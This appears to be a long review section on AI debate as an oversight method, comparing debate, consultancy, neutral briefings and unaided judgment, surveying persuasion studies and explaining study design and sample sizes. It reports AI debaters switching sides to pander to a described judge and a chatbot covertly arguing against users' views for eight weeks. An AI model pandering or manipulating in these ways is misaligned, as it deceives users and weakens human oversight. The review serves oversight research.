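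An AI can be persuasive without offering better evidence. Chen, Kalla and Le also had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Opinions changed most when the chatbot urged people to act, for example by signing a petition, though this gives them no evidence that a policy is good. Citing named sources and numbers made no detectable difference, and opinions changed less when the chatbot admitted trade-offs. These correlations don't show that the strategies caused the changes, since a chatbot may urge action mainly when someone already seems receptive. The result on sources is also hard to reconcile with Hackenburg and colleagues' emphasis on the number of claims. In Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments, instructions to concentrate on facts made some models more persuasive but made GPT-5 much less so.

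If two different models debate the road charge, an experimenter can measure the effect of skill by swapping their sides. Suppose the charge wins 64% of verdicts when the stronger model defends it and 52% when the weaker one does. The 12-point gap comes from the difference in skill, and averaging the two results to get 58% cancels that difference if skill helps both sides equally. The experimenter can also detect unequal skill through assigned consultancy, by comparing how far each model moves judges when it argues alone. If the same two models keep the same sides in double consultancy, unequal skill can bias those verdicts too. A briefing by a third writer avoids this bias, but a gap between debate and briefing verdicts might also come from the debate's rebuttals.

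A model may argue better for the side it favours, so using one model for both sides does not guarantee equal skill. Swapping two identical debaters would not reveal this difference. The experimenter would have to repeat the debates with models that favour the other side.

Longer arguments have an advantage because they have room for more good points and because judges may mistake quantity for strength. Equal word limits stop one debater from writing more than the other, but not from packing more claims into the same space. Experimenters can use an assigned consultant to help measure the effect of length by doubling the consultant's speech without adding any facts. If judges then agree with the consultant more often, they are responding to length itself. Quantity can also sway judges in double consultancy when one side's case contains more claims, and in a briefing that lists every claim from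 the debate. Unaided judgment avoids this problem, but comparing unaided verdicts with debate verdicts can't separate the effect of length from the effects of everything else in the debate.

Some positions are easier to argue for. An opponent of the road charge can point to a $9 bill, while a supporter has to explain small time savings across thousands of trips. In Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments, models were about twice as persuasive when they argued for a higher minimum wage, or for lower college fees for illegal immigrants, as when they argued against them. The researchers could not tell why, because the models were trying to persuade different people, opponents of the policies in one case and supporters in the other.

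This fault is the hardest to expose. Swapping the debaters does not help, because whoever opposes the charge gets the $9 argument. Assigned and double consultancy have the same problem, and open consultancy could make it worse, since an advocate trained to persuade will choose the easier side. Unaided judges may have thought of the $9 on their own. A neutral briefing has the best chance of exposing the fault, because its writer can give the time savings as much prominence as the bill. But if support for the charge is higher after the briefing, the experimenter still has to decide whether the briefing corrected an unfair advantage or gave the weaker case too much help.

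### When is persuasion a good sign?

Oversight by debate works only if good reasons can persuade the judges. Khan, Hughes and colleagues found in 2024 that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, which would be surprising if persuasion were mostly trickery. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could leave people better informed if its claims are accurate and people can absorb them. On this view, how much judges change their verdicts is not evidence against a debate.

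Even if persuasive skill helps judges overall, that does not show that any particular change of verdict was sound. The judges in Khan, Hughes and colleagues' study heard both sides and could see which quotations were real. The people in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments heard one side, and nobody checked its claims for them. The two studies do not contradict each other, because the first measured the accuracy of verdicts and the second the accuracy of claims. Together they suggest that persuasive skill helps judges most when an opponent or a tool can expose falsehoods.

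The most direct way to tell sound persuasion from unsound is to change the evidence and the wording separately. Suppose the supporter's speech cites a traffic study that covers a full year. A second version changes only the study's length, to one week. A third keeps the year-long study but makes the speech longer and more polished. Judges who weigh reasons should respond to the weaker study and ignore the polish. If the supporter loses 4 points with the weaker study and gains 9 with the polish, style is affecting the verdict more than evidence is. This test doesn't require knowing whether the city should charge drivers, only that a year of data is better evidence than a week. Liu and colleagues measured only the effect of style, finding that rhetorical tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 points.

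Experimenters can also check individual claims when they can't check the verdict. If they tell judges which claims in the debate were false, judges who relied on those claims should reconsider. A large shift back toward their original views would mean that much of the change rested on false claims. A small shift would be harder to interpret, because the false claims may have mattered little or the judges may be keeping a view they no longer have good reason to hold.

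Judges' own impressions are a poor guide to whether a debate has improved their judgment. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were as strongly linked as accurate ones to listeners feeling they had learned a lot. Asking councillors whether a debate was informative would therefore not show whether it had informed them. This does not make the listeners irrational, because people who cannot check a claim can't be expected to give it less weight when it is false.

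Whether a change of mind lasts is not a much better test. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effects may have faded because people reconsidered and rejected a bad argument, or because they forgot a good one.

These tests work best for the factual parts of a dispute. If a councillor turns against the charge after hearing about a nurse who drives to night shifts and can barely afford it, an experimenter can check whether the nurse exists and how many drivers are in the same position. Correcting an exaggerated number might reverse the councillor's view. If it does not, the councillor may have been swayed by a vivid story, or may sincerely believe that a city should not impose such a burden on even a few people.

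## What has happened on questions of policy and value?

Hearing both sides of a question of policy or value usually leaves people closer to the opinion they would have held with no arguments than hearing one side does. Whether that improves their judgment depends on the standard, and researchers have used very different ones. Political scientists have asked whether people choose in line with their own values, and legal researchers have asked whether a bias planted beforehand disappears. AI researchers have mostly recorded which side won or whether anyone changed their mind.

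### AI debates about moral dilemmas

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran debates and consultancies on 145 questions with no answer key. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash argued, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged.

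To establish each debater's views, the researchers first asked each model 300 questions several times, then asked reworded versions, and dropped every question on which any model changed its answer. Before an exchange, they gave a model a description of the judge, written to clash with the model's own view, and let it choose which side to defend. For example, a model that had put duty ahead of revenge might be told that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice.

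The models often switched to the side that the described judge would presumably like, but rarely switched when they had no description. This is a problem for open consultancy, where the advocate's choice of side is supposed to be evidence of which answer is better. If an advocate backs the road charge because the councillor already likes it, that choice isn't evidence that the charge is better. Adding an opponent did not reliably reduce switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. The experiment can't show whether pandering works, because the real judge didn't have the described character and the researchers had told it to be objective.

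When debaters took turns, the second speaker had an advantage. Each pair of models held 290 such debates, and in five of the six pairs the second speaker won far more than half. The second speaker could answer everything the first had said and also had the last word, so some of the advantage may have come from better rebuttals rather than from the judge favouring whoever spoke last. Either way, speaking order affected verdicts on questions it has no bearing on, such as whether a teacher should report a student.

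Models were also more persuasive when they defended their own prior view, in both debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that some of the questions have a conventional answer. For example, the debaters thought a personal trainer shouldn't claim certificates they don't have, and the judge may well have agreed. If so, a model defending the lie would lose regardless of what it believed. Separating the effect of a model's belief from the strength of its case would take questions on which the debaters' prior views differ.

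Another result counts against the team's reading. They gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model, one for that model's own view and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5 more often chose the argument against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The arguments for the model's own view therefore won more verdicts even though GPT-5 rated them lower, as one would expect if the side mattered more than the quality of the argument.

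Each question came up many times, with different models on each side, and the judge usually gave the same answer. The last column shows the average consistency that coin tosses would produce, which is above 50% because a handful of tosses rarely splits evenly.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Share giving the more common answer | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
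| Debate, taking turns | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Debate, writing at the same time | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

Each answer had a consultant in half of the eight consultancies, so a judge who gives the same answer 77.7% of the time can have an average advocate effect of at most about 45 percentage points, which is still large enough to matter.

Differences in the models' skill mattered less than the win rates suggest. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, o3 beat Gemini 80% of the time, excluding ties. A tie usually means that the same answer won whichever model defended it. Across all six pairs, only 185 of a possible 870 results were not ties.

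Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly followed its own prior beliefs. They may be right, but a judge that weighed both cases carefully and reached the same conclusion each time would be just as consistent. The team did not record the judge's unaided verdicts, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

### Is a neutral verdict a good one?

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) used neutrality as their standard. They collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, including whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music and whether there are parallel universes. Where they had data on people's answers, they generally kept a question only if no answer had more than 70% support.

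Five AI models addressed these questions in three settings. When answering directly, a model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. When judging two prepared answers, it could prefer one or declare a tie. In the debates, two copies of a model argued for three rounds, and a third copy could pick a winner or declare a tie. Models were generally most neutral when they answered directly. After debates, they took sides more often on controversial questions, matters of taste, moral dilemmas and unsolved scientific problems. The few exceptions were mostly on questions about social norms and the interpretation of short texts, where debate made some of the Llama models more neutral.

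This is not obviously a fault in debate. A judge can think a question is debatable and still think one side argued it better, because a tie describes the arguments rather than the question. Radharapu and colleagues also found in preliminary tests that GPT-4o often picked a side when answering directly unless the instructions offered neutrality as an option, so its neutral answers were partly a product of the instructions. A tie would also be of little use to a councillor who has to vote on the road charge.

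A more serious concern is that an AI judge's confident verdicts may not be a good substitute for human judgments. On questions with data on human opinion, the judges that most consistently took sides were the worst at matching the spread of human answers. Developers who used such verdicts for training would be rewarding one side of a real disagreement. Radharapu and colleagues accept, however, that a developer might reasonably want a model to take a stand on some disputed questions.

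They also conclude that judges keep their initial stance whichever models debate. Their evidence is that each judge declared ties about equally often for different debaters. A judge could do that and still pick different winners, so this is weaker evidence of fixed opinions than the repeated verdicts in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

AI models respond to arguments, but how much they respond depends on wording that should be irrelevant. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares the opinions models give without arguments to those they give after arguments for only one side. Most answers that were negative or neutral at first stayed that way. Among those that changed, the most common change was to agree with the arguments. Models were easier to convince when the question and the arguments were in personal terms, such as "I agree", than when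 the question asked for a plain yes or no. An experimenter comparing consultancy with unaided judgment could therefore change the advocate's measured effect just by rewording the question.

The apparent identity of the person arguing may also matter. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes experiments in which one or two simulated users try to move an AI model on 62 political propositions. Real left-wing users would mostly defend left-wing positions, which makes the effect of a user's politics hard to separate from the effect of the position. The researchers therefore wrote arguments on both sides of every proposition for each political outlook. A left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it extends the power of the state. An experiment on road charges could use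 the same method to check whether an AI judge is swayed by the reasons or by the kind of person who usually gives them.

### One frame, two frames or none

Political scientists compared one-sided and two-sided presentation for years before anyone tried it with AI advocates. They study *frames*, which are ways of presenting an issue that emphasise one consideration. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked survey respondents whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. The share who said yes was 85% when the question stressed free speech and 45% when it stressed the risk of violence. Such a large gap from changing a single phrase seems to show that people have no real opinion.

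Sniderman and Theriault thought the gap came mainly from one-sided questions, since people usually hear both sides in politics, so they gave some respondents both frames. In AI debate terms, one frame is a very short consultancy and two are a very short double consultancy. People who heard both frames were more likely to choose the position that matched their general political principles.

This is the *value-consistency* standard. The researcher measures people's values separately, decides which verdict each value favours, and checks how closely verdicts follow values in each condition. Suppose some councillors care most about clean air and others about costs to low earners. These are invented shares backing the road charge:

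| What the councillors heard | Clean air first | Costs to low earners first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supporter only | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| The opponent only | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| Both | 75% | 30% | 45 |

When a councillor hears only one advocate, the verdict depends heavily on which one is speaking. Hearing both makes it depend more on what the councillor cares about. This result is attractive because it doesn't require the experimenter to say whether clean air matters more than costs to low earners.

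The standard rewards people for ignoring facts. Suppose the councillors who care about low earners learn that most low earners take the bus and would gain from faster streets. Some of these councillors might support the charge because of their values, but the experimenter would count them as inconsistent. A councillor who votes by political reflex and reads nothing would score perfectly. The experimenter also has to choose which values to measure, and an argument may persuade people by showing them that a different value is at stake. A high score is therefore most informative when the facts are settled and people only have to weigh their values.

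Presenting both sides doesn't always cancel the effect of framing, either. Dennis Chong and James Druckman, in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), tested many combinations of frames on adults and students, with a control group who read none. One issue was a proposal to limit urban growth. They first had other people rate how persuasive various frames were. The strong arguments were protecting open space (for the limits) and higher housing costs (against). The weak ones were building closer communities (for) and the claim that voters lacked the knowledge to decide (against).

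Chong and Druckman found that two strong opposing frames tended to offset each other, leaving opinion near the control group's. But a strong frame prevailed over a weak one, even when people heard the weak one more often. Sometimes adding the weak frame moved people further towards the strong side than the strong frame alone did. So a debate between unequal cases may be more persuasive than a consultancy. The stronger side may not have the better argument, though, because Chong and Druckman measured strength by how persuasive people found a frame and warned against treating that as intellectual or moral merit.

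Participants in these studies also could not choose what to read. When participants in a later framing experiment on health care policy could choose, they kept the opinion they had formed from the first frame and rejected later frames.

Checking the facts in a debate does not remove framing. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can steer how a judge interprets evidence while saying only true things. For example, "nine dollars a day" and "less than the price of parking" could both accurately describe the same toll. The paper adds that a debate may leave the judge with a slanted impression that affects later decisions, even if the verdict is right.

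### Rival lawyers and a neutral presenter

*Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972), by John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind, came closest to comparing a debate with a neutral briefing. It tested the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's claim that hearing rival advocates stops a judge from deciding too early on the basis of what seems familiar.

Participants judged an assault case in which the defendant claimed self-defence. The researchers first biased some of them by having them read about similar cases in which the defendant had clearly acted unlawfully. Everyone then heard the same facts, either from two people, one for each side, or from a single person, in a simplified version of the inquisitorial procedure that many European courts use.

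After hearing one neutral presenter, people who had read the earlier cases were still more inclined to find the defendant guilty than those who had not. This bias was much weaker when people heard two opposed presenters instead.

This standard of success is cleverer than most because it doesn't require knowing whether the defendant was guilty. The earlier cases are irrelevant, so any influence they have is a mistake. The result also suggests that a debate can add something to a briefing with the same facts.

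Three things limit what this result shows. Participants had held their bias for only minutes, whereas a councillor may have disliked road charges for twenty years. The neutral condition was also a poor model of an inquisitorial court, where the judge leads the questioning and does not just listen. And a smaller gap between biased and unbiased people doesn't prove that either group judged well, since deciding by coin toss would also remove the gap.

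The same researchers also found a drawback in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), in which law students acting as lawyers had to gather the facts themselves. Those with a weak case searched harder, so the decision-maker received evidence that was more evenly balanced than the evidence as a whole.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues tested whether adversarial or inquisitorial procedures uncover more facts. Participants played the parties in a dispute that turned on a hidden fact. The experimenters knew the fact, so they could check whether it came out. The inquisitorial procedure did better when only one party knew anything about the fact, but the adversarial procedure did better when the other party had a clue, because that party then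 knew what to ask.

On this evidence, neither procedure is better in general. If a toll system's operator has an unpublished forecast that the opponents don't know about, the councillor is better off with an investigator who can demand documents.

### A critic or a counter-plan?

Management researchers have studied how executives should take advice on strategy, where the right answer often never becomes known. Charles Schwenk pooled their experiments in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990). The experiments compared three methods, each with a close relative in AI oversight:

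- In the *expert approach*, the decision-maker receives one recommendation and the reasons for it, as in open consultancy.
- In *devil's advocacy*, a critic also attacks the recommendation but offers no alternative, as in the AI debates between a proposer and a critic.
- In *dialectical inquiry*, the decision-maker receives a plan and a counter-plan based on opposite assumptions, which is closer to a debate between two fixed answers.

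Schwenk found that devil's advocacy was more effective than the expert approach, but did not establish the same for dialectical inquiry. This resembles Elasky and colleagues' finding that, on programming problems, a critic helped AI judges but a second consultant with its own solution did not.

The studies behind this result scored answers in different ways. In some, people made forecasts that researchers could check against known figures. In others, assessors rated the quality of recommendations on a business case. Such ratings are a reasonable substitute for an answer key, but an assessor may give credit for a plan that lists many assumptions, whether or not the plan would work.

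Ranking methods by participants' satisfaction can give a different result from ranking them by the quality of the recommendations. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had 120 MBA students work on a case in small groups. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced better-rated recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but members of the consensus groups were happier with their group and more willing to accept its decision.

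### Judging chatbots by how opinions move

In most newer experiments with AI and human participants, people talked to one chatbot and researchers then measured their opinions. The researchers have needed a way to judge whether a change of opinion was good.

Researchers often count less polarisation as success. In an experiment with 811 Americans, a chatbot given a set of fact-checked arguments tried to move people towards the midpoint of a scale on US support for Ukraine. These people ended up closer to the midpoint than those who discussed the same topic with a neutral chatbot. The neutral conversation is a better control than no conversation because it shows that discussing the topic was not enough to cause the change. But no evidence supports the midpoint as the right conclusion.

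Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, measured several outcomes and found mixed results. They had 469 Americans argue with a chatbot about issues such as postal voting, while 58 wrote an essay alone. Some defended their own view and others had to defend the opposite one.

Among people defending their own view, those who faced the chatbot moved 0.43 standard deviations further towards the other side than those who wrote essays. They also reported more understanding of opponents in the moment, by 0.74 standard deviations, but their support for democratic norms was 0.35 standard deviations lower. Whether the chatbot looks like a success or a failure therefore depends on which outcome is measured. All three figures are uncertain because the essay groups were small. For these participants, it made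 no significant difference whether the chatbot argued as an opponent or discussed the issue as a partner.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses a more demanding standard by testing whether talking to an AI model changes opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll did. Participants discussed one of 12 topics with one of six models, and a quarter of them talked about travel instead, as a control. The standard's authority comes from the polls, but it is uncertain whether the polls' briefings or their discussions changed people's minds. If new evidence has appeared since a poll, as it has on New York's road charge, a well-informed person ought to depart from the poll's result.

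Only a few of these experiments include anything like a debate. *Argumentative Experience* (Lease and colleagues, 2024) compared a system in which several AI characters debated a controversial topic with a search system that returned material for two opposing positions, and used eye tracking to see what people read. The debate did not significantly increase attention to opposing views or move people away from their earlier beliefs. It did seem to protect against bias linked to individual habits of thinking, which loosely resembles Thibaut, Walker and Lind's result.

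### What carries over to AI advocates?

Block and colleagues' result should carry over best to AI debate, because it depends on what each side knows rather than on human psychology. It also fits Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, in which competition is most reliable when each advocate can reveal anything the other can.

The framing results depend on listeners overlooking considerations that nobody mentions. People who hear only about free speech, for example, may not think of violence. Human judges are prone to this whether a person or an AI system writes the arguments, so an opponent should still help. An AI judge probably encountered the main arguments on both sides in training, so it may need the reminder less. That would fit the finding that the models kept most of their opinions after a one-sided case.

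Debate offset a bias that was minutes old, but it is less clear that it can offset a long-held one. Rahman and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy among people with strong views on COVID-19. But in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, people who started out less confident gained more from debate. On questions of opinion and value, He and colleagues found that during a debate, AI models' beliefs still tended to move further in the direction they already leaned.

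The law students' uneven searching was a matter of effort, and searching takes an AI system little effort. AI debate could still produce the same false balance, because equal word limits give a weak case as much space as a strong one.

Some of the trouble with devil's advocates is social. A junior manager may hesitate to attack the boss's plan, and colleagues may resent the attack. An AI critic has no career to protect, so it lacks that reason to hesitate. But *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, 2001) found that people thought more creatively when they faced someone who really disagreed than someone playing a part, and a debater with an assigned side is playing a part. Something similar might explain why the AI models won more often when defending their own view, unless they won because their case was stronger.

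Competing frames offset each other only when they are about equally strong. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, limits on length and speed removed AI's advantage over coached debaters. An AI debater would need similar limits for an even contest with a person. Debates between two different AI models may need limits too.

Finally, most of these experiments required people to pay attention. Kalla and colleagues (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of those then had one openly persuasive conversation. The quiet arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point and the openly persuasive conversation by 21. A councillor who must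 read a debate before voting is in much the same position as the people in that conversation, but one who receives the transcript among forty other documents and can skip it may hardly be affected by either side.

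## How should a four-condition study be designed and read?

Comparing debate with consultancy, a neutral briefing and unaided judgment takes six groups of judges, because consultancy needs one group for each side and a third that reads both consultants' cases (double consultancy). Suppose the judges must decide whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. One group answers without reading any arguments. Each of the other five first reads either a neutral briefing, a consultant's case for the charge, a consultant's case against it, both cases, or a debate.

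Results from the road charge alone might depend on something peculiar to it, such as the $9 bill. The experimenter could instead use 40 questions that cities face and researchers have studied, including whether to make buses free, lower speed limits or stop requiring parking spaces in new buildings. Because an overall verdict mixes facts with values, judges should also answer some factual sub-questions. A few of these should have settled answers that most judges won't know, so that the experimenter can check the judges' accuracy. Judges in a condition that does well on those few may not do equally well on the rest.

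### What to randomise and what to match

A study should randomly assign judges to groups and questions, and randomly choose who speaks first in each debate. In Liu and colleagues' detective stories, judges identified the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the accuser always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two. The gap could therefore reflect a large advantage for the first speaker, or it could mean that two of the stories were easier.

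An AI model writes a different debate each time, and some will be better than others. If everyone in a group reads the same text, the experimenter can't tell whether the result came from the format or from the quality of that text. Writing several debates, briefings and consultancies for each question and assigning them to participants at random would solve this.

The same model should write all the texts, using the same file of studies and the same instructions about accuracy. Judges in every group should read finished texts, without being able to ask questions. They should answer only once, after reading, because giving an early answer can affect a later one.

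A study can't match debate and consultancy on both total length and words per speaker. If every text has 600 words, each debater gets 300 and a lone consultant gets 600. Cutting the consultant to 300 would give each speaker the same number of words but leave the judge with half as much to read. It is probably better to match the total and test a 300-word consultancy on a few questions to check whether the choice matters.

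The evidence on how much length matters is mixed. When Hackenburg and colleagues held their AI persuader to human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) halved the length of an AI's arguments against people's conspiracy beliefs and detected no loss of effect. They could have missed a loss of several points, so matching word counts is still safer.

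To prevent skimming, Liu and colleagues made judges stay on each turn for a minimum time and excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute. Marusich and colleagues revealed each explanation word by word and showed the answer buttons only at the end. Either method would work if it applied equally to every group that reads a text.

Excluding people after they have been assigned to a condition can bias the comparison, because a longer or duller condition may lose more of them. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, 5.1% of people dropped out of a conversation with an AI, compared with 0.8% of those who read a single message. The main results held when the researchers repeated their analysis and counted every dropout as someone whose belief had not changed.

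Six groups allow 15 pairwise comparisons. Even if no condition had any effect, at least one comparison would look statistically significant more than a third of the time. The experimenter should therefore choose the important comparisons before collecting data. The four most useful are the briefing against unaided judgment, the two consultants against each other (which gives the advocate effect), debate against the briefing, and debate against double consultancy.

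Holm's method, a standard correction for multiple comparisons, tests the strongest of four results at a threshold of 1.25% instead of the usual 5%, the next at 1.7%, and so on. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* applies it to groups of tests that its researchers declared beforehand.

### How many judges does it take?

Suppose the true share favouring the charge is *p*₁ in one condition and *p*₂ in another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each condition needs about

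*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent judgments. The number 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. To tell 50% from 60%, *n* is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or 385, and slightly more cautious versions of the formula give about 390. Smaller differences are much more expensive, since telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 judgments per condition. Testing at the stricter 1.25% threshold raises the figure for a ten-point difference to about 550.

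The experimenter may also want to compare two gaps. For example, debate might raise support by ten points more than a briefing does on factual questions but make no difference on questions of value. This comparison includes the sampling error of four groups instead of two, so each group needs twice as many judgments for the same precision, about 780 instead of 390. With four groups instead of two, the total rises fourfold, from about 780 to 3,120.

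Researchers can easily overlook that detecting a difference between two effects takes a larger sample than detecting one effect. A fertility trial, *Gonadotropin therapy in idiopathic hypogonadal non-obstructive azoospermia (APHRODITE Groups 3–4)*, needed about 388 patients per group to detect a rise in success from 40% to 50%, and its planners raised the total to about 860 to allow for dropouts. They then described this total as enough to detect a ten-point difference in the treatment's effect between two kinds of patient, but the same arithmetic gives only about a 30% chance of detecting it.

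Carro and colleagues planned for at least 20 people in each of ten cells, one for each combination of five conditions and two kinds of starting belief. They were looking for what statisticians call a medium-sized interaction. With yes-or-no answers, this means the accuracy gap between the two belief groups would typically vary by about 25 points from one condition to another. They would probably have missed a much smaller interaction.

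A study can need fewer judges if it asks them how likely an answer is to be right as well as asking for a verdict. Costello and colleagues could detect a difference of six or seven points on a 100-point belief scale with about 130 people in one group and 333 in the other. Detecting a difference of six or seven percentage points in yes-or-no verdicts would take roughly 900 people in each group. Costello and colleagues also measured beliefs beforehand and could adjust for each person's starting point, so the reduction would be smaller in a study that asks judges only once.

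All these figures are for independent judgments, but several judgments by one person are not independent. Someone who dislikes one city charge will probably dislike others. If each person judges *m* questions and any two verdicts by the same person have correlation *r*, the effective number of independent verdicts is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. If 49 people judge eight questions each and the correlation is 0.1, their 392 verdicts are equivalent to about 230 independent ones.

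A million verdicts on the road charge would give a precise measure of debate's effect on that question, but wouldn't show its effect on verdicts about bus fares. Suppose debate raises support by an average of ten points more than a briefing does, and this difference has a standard deviation of 15 points between questions. Detecting the average difference would then take about 20 questions, however many people judged each one. With 40 questions, it could take up to 700 judges in each group, rather than 390. Liu and colleagues' 369 judges read debates about only four stories, so their result is less certain to hold for new stories than if the debates had covered more.

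The same applies to AI judges. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI models, but on only 100 pairs of statements. Asking one model the same question a thousand times also tells us little about other models.

### Reading an invented result

Suppose 400 people in each group judge whether the city should charge drivers. These results are invented:

| What the judges read | Share choosing the charge |
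|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Neutral briefing | 55% |
| Consultant for the charge | 75% |
| Consultant against the charge | 35% |
| Double consultancy | 56% |
| Debate | 57% |

With groups of this size, chance can easily produce a difference of up to seven points between two conditions that have the same effect.

The advocate effect is 75 − 35 = 40 points, far more than chance would produce. At least 40 in every 100 people like these would have given a different verdict if they had heard the other consultant. That is a reason not to rely on a single consultant here, whether or not the charge is a good idea. Debate avoids the problem by always presenting both sides, but so do the briefing and double consultancy.

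Support is five points higher after the briefing than with no arguments, which could be chance. After the debate it is seven points higher, which is at the edge of what chance might produce and would not be statistically significant after correcting for several tests. The debate and the briefing differ by only two points, and the true difference could be anywhere from about five points in the briefing's favour to nine in the debate's, so these results don't show that debate changes minds and a briefing does not.

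This doesn't show that the debate and the briefing have the same effect, either. To claim that, the experimenter has to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter. Showing that two conditions are within five points of each other would take about 1,700 judges per group. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, set a similar range when they tested whether AI-written explanations of an energy forecast helped AI judges. In one experiment they found no significant benefit, but their analysis gave only a 35% probability that the effect was inside the range, so they could not rule out a useful effect.

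The one-point gap between debate and double consultancy doesn't suggest that the replies changed the overall result. The replies may still have changed individual verdicts in both directions, but comparing separate groups can't show this.

The consultant for the charge seems more persuasive than the consultant against it only if we measure from the unaided share, where the first raised support by 25 points and the second lowered it by 15. Measured from the briefing, both moved support by 20 points, from 55% to 75% and 35%. Chance could also explain the difference between 25 and 15 points.

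### What each pattern could mean

The experimenter should write down the possible interpretations before seeing any results, because nearly every pattern has both an innocent and a worrying explanation.

| Pattern | Innocent reading | Worrying reading | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate matches the briefing | Judges responded to the evidence, which both texts contained | Both texts have the same slant, or judges skimmed them | Have a different model or a subject expert write a second briefing |
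| Debate departs from the briefing | An opponent exposed a weakness that the briefing passed over | One side was easier to argue or better written | Add the debate's new facts to the briefing and see if the gap closes |
| Debate matches double consultancy | The two opening cases already covered the main objections | The debaters' replies were poor, or judges ignored good ones | Plant an error that only a reply can correct |
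| Debate follows the stronger consultant | That consultant had the better case | Persuasive skill works even against an opponent | Remove the evidence from that side's speeches |
| All conditions agree | The evidence is clear, or judges already knew it | Judges paid no attention, or they share a bias with the model | Change an important fact and see if verdicts move |

"Stronger" in the fourth row means only that a consultant moved more verdicts when arguing alone. If debate had produced 72% support in the invented study, close to the 75% that followed the case for the charge, the opponent would have had little effect. The objections might have been weak, or judges might have preferred the supporter's style.

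Agreement between all six groups would be the most surprising result, because it would mean that even two consultants arguing for opposite answers made no difference to people's verdicts. That would be reassuring if the question had an obvious answer, but if the question was disputed, the experimenter should first check whether people read the texts.

### Arguments emptied of evidence

A study can test whether judges respond to reasons by removing the reasons from a speech and keeping the rest. The altered speech for the road charge would have the same length, confidence and polish as the original, but no studies, numbers or arguments. It might call the charge "the step a confident modern city takes". If judges favour the charge just as often when its supporter gives this speech instead of the original, the supporter's evidence was not what persuaded them.

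Costello and colleagues came close to this in conversations with a single AI. Their first experiment involved 1,290 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory. In the standard version, GPT-4 argued against the theory with evidence, and belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Some of that drop may not be due to persuasion, because in their second experiment belief fell by 1.4 points among people who talked to an AI about an unrelated topic.

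Other changes had no detectable effect, including warning people that the AI would try to change their minds, presenting the conversation as a debate, and asking the AI to inform instead of persuade. Evidence and reasoning therefore seem to explain most of the fall in belief, at least when an AI argues against a theory that the evidence contradicts. In a road-charge debate, by contrast, both sides would have real evidence to cite.

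An AI rater found that the emptied version also contained many more stories and metaphors, and more appeals to empathy, than the original. The seven-point gap understates how much evidence matters if these additions persuade people, and overstates it if they put people off. Experimenters should check emptied speeches for such substitutions before using them.

A simpler method is to swap in a text about a different case. Lukassen and colleagues asked two AI models to judge how far off each weekly energy forecast was. The models were right 45.0% of the time with no explanation, 47.9% with an explanation of that forecast and 45.8% with an explanation of another week's forecast. Their average confidence was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 respectively on a five-point scale. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence regardless of its content. The evidence is only suggestive,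 because the rise in confidence with another week's explanation fell just short of statistical significance.

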